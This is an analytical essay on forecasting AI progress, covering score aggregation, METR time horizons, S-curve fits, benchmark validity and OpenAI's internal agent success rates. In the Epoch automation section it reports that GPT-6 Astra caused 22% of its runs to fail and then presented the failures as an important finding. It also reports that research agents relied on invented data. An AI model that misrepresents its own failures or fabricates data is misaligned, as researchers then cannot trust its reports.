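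In a plain average, superhuman scores make up for weak ones. Capping every score at 100 prevents this. The capped average starts at 85 and reaches 92.5 after two years, when the skill that started at 80 reaches the cap. From then on, only the weakest skill can raise the average, by 1.25 points a year. The average reaches 100 only when every skill does, which is eight years from the start.

Some averages also penalise weak scores without a cap. The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product, and the harmonic mean is 4 divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

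| Rule | Years until the combined score reaches 100 |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.1 |
| Geometric mean | 1.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.9 |
| Capped average | 8 |
| Weakest skill | 8 |

In this example, the cap affects the date far more than the kind of average does. The pass mark also matters. If a capped average of 95 is enough, the date is only four years away, when the system's weakest skill is still at 80.

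### Work that needs every skill

Suppose a project has ten steps, each step needs a different skill, and one failure ruins the project. If a system's reliability at step $i$ is $r_i$ and failures are independent, its chance of finishing is the product

$$P = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_{10}$$

A system that is 91.1% reliable at each step of a ten-step project finishes 39% of projects. Another system is 99% reliable at nine steps and 20% reliable at the tenth. Its average is also 91.1%, but it finishes only 18% of projects. Perfecting its nine strong skills would raise its completion rate to 20%, while improving the weak one from 20% to 60% would raise the rate to 55%.

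Independence means that failing at one step doesn't change the chance of failing at another. This assumption is often wrong, because some projects are harder than others at every step. If the even system's failures all fell on the same projects, it would finish 91% of projects. The uneven system can't finish more than 20%, however its failures are distributed.

The usual reply is that people can work around a weak skill in most cases. If a person takes over the tenth step and succeeds 99% of the time, 90% of projects succeed. A company can also redesign the work, for example by replacing scanned forms with digital ones for a system that reads images badly. And if somebody can tell a good attempt from a bad one, the system can try again. If each try has a 20% chance of success, ten independent tries have an 89% chance of producing at least one success, which would raise the success rate of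 the whole project to 82%.

Repeated tries help less than this in practice, because AI systems tend to fail at the same tasks each time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% they would have expected if the runs were independent.

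Multiplying probabilities can also produce a forecast. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) list ten conditions for AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. Their probabilities range from 16%, for running costs below $25 an hour, to 95%, for avoiding a severe depression, and the product of all ten is 0.4%. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number, and that the method can mislead if forecasters overlook other paths to the same result or forget that each probability should assume the earlier conditions have come true. They think they avoided both errors. But even if every condition had an 80% probability, the product would be only 11%, so the forecast depends almost entirely on whether all ten conditions are necessary.

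### The ten-domain AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores how close AI is to the abilities of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed through about a century of factor analysis. The score has ten domains worth 10 percentage points each, and most are divided further. Mathematics, for instance, has 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus.

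| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Weighting the domains equally is a choice made to reward breadth. It gives the three memory domains 30% of the score, three times as much as mathematics.

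The total is a capped average in which each domain contributes at most 10 points, so only a system with full marks in every domain reaches 100%. Extending the total can give a misleading date. It rose 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a straight line through the two scores reaches 100% in early 2029. But GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 on memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, which account for 23 of its 43 missing points, so extending each domain's line separately gives no date for reaching 100%.

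Two models are too few to show a trend. The project's website still listed these two scores in August 2026, and there seems to be no published score for a newer model. Anyone scoring GPT-6 Astra would have to decide whether the notes it keeps across context windows count as long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score measures human-level cognition and doesn't directly predict automation.

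Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the average hides the zeros. His alternative uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent $p$:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$. $M_p$ is the plain average when $p = 1$, the geometric mean in the limit as $p$ approaches 0, and the harmonic mean when $p = -1$. Lower values of $p$ give more influence to the weakest domain. Fourati's final score is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. With this score, GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5, for which he uses a total of 58%, drops to 24%.

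These numbers depend heavily on how he handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using 1% of full marks instead would give nearly 40%. Fourati points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. This hardly confirms the 24% figure, because percentages on two different tests have no common unit.

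His measure is more useful for showing where progress would matter. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0% to 30% of full marks, the plain average would gain 3 points, while the geometric mean would jump from 16% to about 55%. A forecaster who uses such a measure should expect the score to change little for long periods, then jump when somebody fixes the worst weakness.

### Time horizons in different domains

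METR measures time horizon mostly on software tasks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended the measure to other kinds of work by combining published model scores on nine existing benchmarks with estimates of how long the tasks take people.

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
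| Using a computer or web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful value | None |

Models correctly answered well over half of the questions about hour-long videos. Longer videos didn't make the questions much harder, so success didn't fall to 50% at any video length.

Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives an example of the gap between domains. AI could quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read, but the best systems of the time scored little more than 40% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use on which people took a median of about 112 seconds per task.

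Differences in level and differences in growth have very different effects on a forecast. If a domain's time horizon is $h$ and doubles every $d$ months, it reaches a target $H$ after

$$d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{H}{h}\right)\ \text{months}$$

Take a target of 10,000 minutes, which is roughly a month of full-time work:

| Starting time horizon | Doubling time | Time to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
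| 100 minutes | 4 months | 2.2 years |
| 2 minutes | 4 months | 4.1 years |
| 100 minutes | 20 months | 11 years |

A domain that starts fifty times lower but doubles just as fast stays a little under two years behind, while one that doubles more slowly falls further behind every year. A good forecast therefore depends more on each domain's growth rate than on its current level.

METR's growth rates are rough. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, so METR had to assume how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, this assumption made progress look faster than it did in the detailed data. METR also had hardly any domains with short time horizons, so it couldn't tell whether weak domains usually catch up or stagnate. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that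 these benchmarks mostly leave out. METR concluded that the date of automation, for AI research or the whole economy, will probably depend on the last skills AI acquires.

No later study seems to update the whole comparison, but some cover parts of it. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks time horizons for cyber tasks. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because, without the limit, models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. Its estimates of longer horizons are based on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

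Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) cover a much wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They had experienced workers rate AI answers to about 12,000 examples of tasks from across American occupations, leaving out tasks that a language model couldn't help with. An answer counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits. Success rates ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

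Longer tasks were only slightly harder. Making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points, and in roughly half of the job families length made no detectable difference. When success depends so weakly on length, a time horizon means little. Taken literally, the fitted curve for all models puts the 50% time horizon at about 100 hours and the 80% time horizon at under three seconds, far outside the data.

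Growth rates also become hard to interpret. The length of tasks that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's trend for software, but success rates on tasks of a given length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. The two figures are consistent because success rates fall so slowly with task length that doubling the length lowers them by only about 2 points.

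If progress continues at the same pace, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on the length of the task. They call this an upper bound because computing power and algorithms may improve more slowly. If a project needed ten such tasks to succeed, and each succeeded or failed independently, between 28% and 74% of projects would succeed. The forecast could therefore support both the claim that AI will soon do most tasks and the claim that most larger pieces of work will still need a person.

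### Projected dates for four abilities

The researchers who fitted four abilities to AI and human scores also projected when AI would overtake each group of people. For each ability, they followed the record set by the best models, measured how fast it had risen over a year and a half, and extended it at that rate. In the solution that six of their ten runs found, the picture at the end of August 2026 was this:

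| Ability | Best models' position | Projected dates |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Probably above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | Reaching skilled generalists | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | Above average people, near skilled generalists | Experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Legacy question answering | Unknown for current models | No forecast |

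If general intelligence requires AI to match the top groups on all three measured abilities, it would arrive in mid-2028. But the 95% intervals extend several years beyond the estimated dates, some to as late as 2035, and are widest for agentic capabilities.

The other four runs produced an equally good solution, in which AI will soon pass every human group on agentic capabilities but is still below average people on fluid intelligence. In both solutions, fluid intelligence is the last of the three capabilities to reach the level of the top groups, and this order is more reliable than any of the dates.

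A new fit would probably bring these dates forward, because GPT-6 Astra came out days after the forecast and scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests that define fluid intelligence. A bigger problem is that none of the four abilities covers long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero on the ten-domain test. An unmeasured weakness like this could delay AGI long after all the measured abilities had passed human level.

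### Exponential or S-shaped

These projections all extend a recent trend, and several shapes can fit the same recent points. METR fits an exponential curve to its time horizons. An S-shaped alternative is

$$h(t) = \frac{\gamma}{1+e^{-k(t-m)}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the ceiling, $m$ the midpoint and $k$ the growth rate. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, which leaves

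$$h(t) \approx \gamma\,e^{-km}\,e^{kt}$$

Well before its midpoint, an S-curve is almost exponential. Doubling its ceiling and moving its midpoint later by one doubling time barely changes the early values, so we can't estimate the ceiling from early data. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-curve, along with the lack of any sign of a slowdown.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for fifteen leading models. They put its midpoint at 6 June 2025, eight months earlier. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so on this fit time horizons could never exceed twice their June 2025 level. METR estimates a time horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which came out two months after the midpoint. Doubling that figure suggests a ceiling of about 4.6 hours.

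Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, at about 12 hours. The lower end of that model's confidence interval, 5 hours, is above this rough ceiling. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

The S-curve had fitted the earlier data well, with an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon. Measured in minutes and squared, a 10% error on a time horizon of 160 minutes counts sixteen times as much as a 100% error on one of 4 minutes, so the newest models have the most influence on the result. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and say they only wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are.

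Their more interesting idea is that total capability comes from multiplying the contributions of separate technologies, each with its own S-curve. In their fit, progress in base models passed its midpoint in November 2024, and progress in reasoning would pass its midpoint in June 2026. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing quickly until the last one flattens. On this account, the trend looks exponential as long as new breakthroughs arrive soon enough, and a forecaster has to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming.

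*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that every exponential trend ends eventually, but not necessarily when somebody analyses it. For a trend that nobody understands, the post suggests assuming that it will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If a trend is $t$ years old, the chance that it ends within the next $x$ years is then

$$\frac{x}{t+x}$$

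Counted from 2019, the AI trend is seven years old, so the rule gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years. The rule is a sensible guard against predicting a trend's end too early, but its estimate depends on what counts as the trend. If the relevant trend began with reasoning models in September 2024, it is about two years old, and the chance rises to 50%.

Forecasters who agree that progress is exponential can still disagree by months or years about when AI will reach a given milestone. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025. At that pace, the time horizon would grow from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 167 hours, or a working month, by February 2028. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 167 hours by May 2027. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes an earlier guess, made with some acceleration in mind, of 24 hours by the end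 of 2026, but Opus 4.6 had already reached half that by February.

The vertical scale of METR's chart also complicates forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the chart shows both as the same tenfold jump. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth so far, but difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for tasks that take weeks or months. Even if the underlying ability improved at a constant pace, time horizons would grow quickly where difficulty rises slowly and stall where it rises steeply.

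### Whether AI research is the decisive curve

A forecaster may not need to follow every curve if progress in one skill can speed up the rest. AI that does AI research could find better training methods, which would raise the weak skills too. In the four-skill example, suppose the skill at 120 is AI research, and the other skills improve twice as fast once it reaches 140. It reaches 140 after two years, when the weakest skill is at 70. The weakest skill then reaches 100 five years from the start instead of eight, or 3.2 years from the start if the other skills improve five times as fast.

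The objection is that research itself requires several skills, including choosing a question, designing experiments, writing and running code, and judging whether the results mean anything. If research in the example also needed the weakest skill to reach 80, the speed-up would start only after four years. The weakest skill would then reach 100 after a total of six years if the pace doubled, or 4.8 years if it increased fivefold.

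The success rates of OpenAI's agents vary widely between research jobs. A model can also be weak at one part of a job, as a test of Claude Fable 5.2 showed. A professor of entrepreneurship asked it for an original study, and it chose the question, found the data and wrote the analysis. He rated the result above what he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with more analysis and never cut anything. Nobody had checked all the results.

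AI doesn't have to do all of research to speed it up, however. If AI takes over a share $s$ of the work and does it $k$ times as fast as people, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If AI did 80% of the work ten times as fast, research would go 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, research would go only five times as fast, because people would still take as long as before to do the rest. This calculation assumes that the steps follow one another and that nobody reorganises the work. Researchers freed from coding could move to the slow parts or, if they had the computing power, run more experiments and spend less time choosing between them.

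Partial automation already seems to matter, since METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI. This is good evidence that the weakest research skill is not an absolute barrier. It is weaker evidence about skills outside research, because Anthropic's index measures benchmark performance, and faster progress on benchmarks may not carry over to work that few benchmarks cover.

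How far automated research would raise the other curves depends on what is holding them back. For month-long projects, the obstacle is that a model gets little feedback from each attempt. Automated researchers might find a way for models to learn from far fewer attempts, which would also help with skills nobody has thought to list. If they instead made practice tasks cheaper to build, weak skills would improve only as fast as somebody identified them and found a way to score them.

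## Whether a broad set of benchmarks represents real work

Like practice tasks, benchmarks cover only skills that somebody has found a way to score. Developers run a benchmark on every new model, so its designers prefer short tasks that include all the necessary information and have an answer a program can check. Much paid work is different, and Lee points out that even after somebody finishes a task, colleagues may disagree about whether it went well.

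Adding more benchmarks of the same kind makes a collection larger but not much broader. If every pair of $n$ tests has a correlation of $r$, their average varies between models as much as the average of this many unrelated tests:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

At the median correlation of 0.73 that Epoch found, ten tests are equivalent to 1.32 uncorrelated tests, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.36. The extra ninety tests make the average steadier but add almost nothing to what a forecaster knows about work unlike any of the hundred.

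### Whether a test measures what it claims to

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists need the concept because they cannot observe a personality trait directly, only answers to a questionnaire. Kearns applies it to AI, where many people care whether a model can price insurance or file a tax return, but hardly anyone cares how it scores on a particular mathematics benchmark.

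Contamination, where a benchmark's questions are in a model's training data, can make the benchmark less valid. If a model has memorised a share $c$ of the answers and can solve a share $q$ of the other questions, its score is $c + (1-c)q$. A model that can solve 60% of unfamiliar questions scores 68% if it has memorised a fifth of the answers, and 80% if it has memorised half. As the questions spread across the internet, scores can climb for years without any gain in ability. Designers can keep the questions secret, but then outsiders can't check them for mistakes.

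Kearns also points out that answer keys contain errors, that companies have distorted one popular leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, by choosing which results to publish, and that changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can shift a model's score a good deal.

Kearns hopes that many imperfect benchmarks can together give a good estimate, because their errors should partly cancel. This works for errors that are unrelated to one another. If each of the 41 benchmark scores in the current ECI differs from a model's ability at real work by a random 10 points or so, the typical error of their average is only about 1.6 points. But if all 41 scores are also inflated by 15 points, because no benchmark includes an interruption or a client who changes her mind, the average will still be about 15 points too high, and adding more benchmarks with the same omission won't reduce that error.

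Designers also tend to pick tasks that current models fail, since a test that every model passes is useless for comparing them. This makes AI look less capable than it is, and then makes its progress look faster than it is. For example, a designer might collect 1,000 tasks from one profession, find that the best model can do 700, and keep the other 300. That model would score 0% on the finished benchmark. If the next model could do 850 of the original tasks, including the first 700, it would score 50%, although success on the full collection would have risen only from 70% to 85%.

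### Epoch's benchmark audits

In *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October, Stewart (2026) introduced Benchmark Reviews, an Epoch auditing programme meant to help provide consistent information on benchmark quality. Later that month, Mantell and Stewart announced that Epoch had graded one more benchmark as Verified and three as Flawed. Epoch lacked the information to reach a verdict on another four.

Only one of the eight benchmarks got a clean result, which is poor, but eight are too few to show how common flaws are, and Epoch may have started with tests it already doubted. The four without a verdict are also a problem, because people quote scores from benchmarks whose quality they can't judge.

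A test with an accurate answer key can still be unrepresentative of real work. Epoch's Florian Brand and Greg Burnham examined benchmarks meant to reflect economic value and cover a wide range of digital work. According to a list of Epoch's publications on Longterm Wiki, they concluded in February 2026 that AI will become more economically useful as it improves on these tests, but that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to indicate full automation.

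### Tests made from actual work

Two tests from autumn 2025 show how much the choice of tasks matters. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes the first, OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations in nine sectors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped design the tasks, and expert graders compared the results with human work without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to human performance in nearly every sector. OpenAI's models went from winning about 10% of comparisons to 35% in a year.

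A month later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as product design, game development and data analysis. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reports that a panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept each result. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.8%.

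These launch results are a year and several generations of models old, so they are weak evidence of what AI could do in late 2026. The contrast with GDPval still matters. Both tests used paid work and human judges, but GDPval's results suggested that AI had nearly caught up with professionals, while these suggested that it could do almost none of their work. GDPval gives the model the brief, the data and the formatting rules, whereas a freelance client expects a finished product. A forecaster who extended either curve would have described it as a measure of economically valuable work.

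Epoch AI has since tested AI on its own staff's work. Early in 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave AI agents several of his regular tasks, and they failed every one. His *How close is AI to taking my job?* argues that such experiments deserve more attention because all the benchmarks seem to run into the same bottlenecks. In October his colleagues gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help.

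In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would need 100% before it handed a task over. Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as two thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone who knew the subject would have to catch that mistake, which reduces the time saved. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from but still designed a graphic too crowded to read easily.

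The selection effect that distorts benchmarks also appears here. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task makes sense for a test of what AI still can't do, but the leading model's record on the remaining tasks leaves out its clearest success. If Epoch keeps removing tasks this way, "no model meets our standard" could stay true while AI takes over much of the organisation's work.

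Eleven tasks is also a very small sample. A model that could do 20% of all such work would still fail all 11 randomly chosen tasks about 9% of the time. Epoch's standard may be stricter than it sounds, since many human first drafts are sent back for revision too.

In November Hong tested a newer set of models and again found none that met the standard. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, had just set a record of 174 on the ECI. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) say this score is higher than the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. A model can improve a great deal and still fall short of the standard, so Hong's results can't establish that scores on the index are rising faster than performance on real work. The share of requirements met would be a better guide, as long as the tasks stay the same from one test to the next.

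Research is even harder to test fairly, because the result should be new. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a test based on the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, which their authors supplied. AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them because of poor or invented data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half the budget unspent. When an AI reviewer criticised their work, they mostly added caveats.

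The papers were unpublished, so the agents can't have learned the answers in training. But there were only two papers. The reviewers also knew they were reading AI work and may have preferred their own approach.

### OpenAI's records of its own research

A company that uses AI agents every day can avoid the artificiality of tests by recording how the agents perform in its own work. OpenAI published its most detailed figures on 18 November 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The share of research tasks its agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, OpenAI estimates that the share rose from 13% to 35% between March and October.

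Success varies more between types of work than it does between those two lengths. The Russian technology site iXBT gives two further rates in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which fill out the range:

| Research task | Success rate without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
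| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

The figures for broader categories are less extreme. For August to October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

The success rates are estimates. OpenAI explained in an earlier report, from September, that an AI classifier examined sessions in which researchers used coding agents. The classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded when it could find evidence of the true outcome, and it estimated how long a person would have taken. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If 46 of 100 clear cases were successes and another 30 were uncertain, the true success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 58%. The November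 figures use an updated method, as Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, so the two reports should not be combined into one series.

All of these figures are the company's own data about its products, and outsiders can't inspect the sessions. The company was still unusually candid in publishing them. Naam complains that Anthropic has published nothing comparable and that it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report on Anthropic's research.

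Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the tasks aren't a random sample of research either. In September, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. An agent's success rate on delegated work therefore probably overstates its success on research as a whole.

Yet agents that fail more than half the time can be very useful. OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. In another survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. These answers are opinions rather than measurements of output, but they show that agents can be valuable before they fully automate work.

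### Naam's argument

Naam uses these records to argue against forecasts that extend a single line. He estimates that the real tasks on which AI succeeds 80% of the time are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and about nine minutes long at Google. He also converts current models' ECI scores into METR time horizons, using the rule of thumb that five points on the index double the horizon. The resulting horizons are 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google. *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, overestimates the horizon on real tasks by more than a hundredfold. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either forecast implies, so the gap keeps widening.

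He makes some effort to be fair. His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he corrects for vague or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He also acknowledges that *AI 2027* anticipated a difference between benchmark tasks and real ones.

Naam has a good case about the size of the gap. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the most powerful models can complete tasks that take 30 to 40 hours. OpenAI's agents succeed on 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. No reasonable choice of success rate would explain the difference between these figures.

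However, part of the gap could come from how people measure task length. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam mentions estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI says only that its measure is the time a human would take. If its classifier estimates a specialist's time, a 16-minute task at OpenAI could be as long as 160 minutes on METR's scale, and the gap could shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. At a doubling time of four months, the benchmarks' lead over real work would then fall from 20 months to seven.

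His claim that the gap is growing is less secure. Google has published figures for only one period, so the trend comes from OpenAI alone, over four months, at one success threshold. The threshold turns out to matter a great deal. We can get a rough idea by placing OpenAI's two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and drawing a logistic curve through the two success rates for each month, much as METR does:

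| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Progress on real work looks very slow at the 80% success threshold, as Naam says, but it nearly matches METR's benchmark trend at 50%. If benchmark horizons double every four months, they grew 3.4-fold over these seven months, so the gap widened by a factor of 2.6 at the 80% threshold but only 1.3 at 50%.

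The 80% figures are uncertain because they lie far outside the data, and rounding in the published percentages could put the October value anywhere from about 13 to 20 minutes. But Naam found the same slow growth using OpenAI's monthly series. Growth is probably slow because success now depends less on task length. Agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

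High thresholds are also sensitive to faults in the tasks themselves. If 15% of requests are impossible as written, even a perfect agent succeeds only 85% of the time, and an agent must complete 94% of the possible requests to reach 80% overall. Naam's correction addresses this, but its size is a matter of judgment. Neither the 50% nor the 80% threshold is obviously right for forecasting AGI. Someone who wants to leave an agent unattended needs at least 80%, while a researcher who can spot a bad result in a minute may accept 50%.

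A changing mix of tasks could distort the trend in either direction. OpenAI warns that part of its improvement may come from researchers delegating different work. If monitoring and technical questions each make up 10% of requests, launching runs 20%, and the other two tasks 30% each, the five success rates in the table of research tasks give an overall rate of 38%. If monitoring and questions grow to 30% each and the other two shrink to 10% each, the overall rate rises to 58%, although the agents haven't improved at any task.

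Something like this did happen. OpenAI's September report shows that monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work agents do best, grew notably between January and August. So OpenAI's rising figures may overstate how much its models have improved, which would make the true gap larger than Naam thinks. But researchers have also begun to delegate more high-level work. If the tasks in the two-to-four-hour group became harder in ways their length doesn't reflect, the figures understate the progress.

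Evidence from METR is mixed too. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), models did much worse on "messier", less structured tasks, but three extra experiments with somewhat more realistic tasks showed little sign of slower progress. The researchers did not rule out slower progress on the tasks that make up software engineers' jobs. In November 2026, METR tried to test models' judgment by having them design new evaluations. Its staff found none of the designs useful, but a single round of results can't show how quickly models are improving.

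Naam's evidence is strong enough to reject any forecast based on equating a benchmark horizon with the length of job a company can hand over, but not yet strong enough to replace it with a slower trend. Benchmarks also don't always show faster progress than the companies' own measures. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, slightly more than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the whole frontier since late 2024.

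### What a better sample would need

Pollsters can learn something about a whole country from a thousand interviews because they know what population they are sampling. AI evaluations rarely start with a list of the work they are supposed to represent. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, named after an American database of occupations, provides such a list for one field. It divides the work of an AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. OpenAI used the same taxonomy in September to classify its agents' work. The ratings are Epoch's judgments and the list may have gaps, but evaluators could use it to draw real tasks at random from every category, including those nobody delegates to AI.

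The benchmark designers would have to decide, before seeing any results, how much each category counts. Weighting by hours worked, wages or number of requests would give different totals, and there is no neutral choice. Keeping the same weights from year to year at least ensures that a rise in the total comes from better performance and not from a change in the mix. Tasks that AI has mastered, such as Epoch's basic chart, should stay in the sample. A separate measure could track the tasks people actually delegate to AI, since that matters for the economy.

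For a fair human baseline, people should do the same tasks with the same information as the AI, and reviewers should judge the work without knowing who produced it. Otherwise reviewers may treat an AI result that needs revision as a failure but accept a colleague's as a normal draft. Evaluators should also say whether the people were specialists or generally skilled, because this could change the measured length of a task by up to a factor of ten.

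Some benchmark tasks have to be ones developers cannot obtain in advance, such as tasks drawn from unpublished research or newly released products. When Epoch tested models on the video game Slay the Spire, which is nearly ten years old, it added the sequel, which came out in 2026 and about which models know less. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, and top human players win an estimated 95% of runs there, compared with 85% in the original. Even relative to those players, Astra did better in the sequel, with over a third of their win rate compared with about a fifth in the original. This makes it unlikely that its results depend mainly on memorised advice.

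Finally, evaluators should publish results for each kind of task. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that developers should measure and describe a model's whole profile of strengths and weaknesses, partly for safety. With results for each task type, forecasters can apply their own weights, or look at the weakest skill instead of the average, without repeating the tests.

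The main obstacle is the amount of labor required. If a model can do 5% of some kind of work, evaluators need 59 tasks of that kind to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Covering sixty kinds of AI research this way would take about 3,500 tasks, each with a human baseline and expert graders. The team that tested agents on two unpublished papers spent more than a hundred hours just reading the logs. Evaluators could start with far fewer tasks if they concentrated on the kinds of work where forecasts disagree most and used less labor-intensive automatic tests for the rest.
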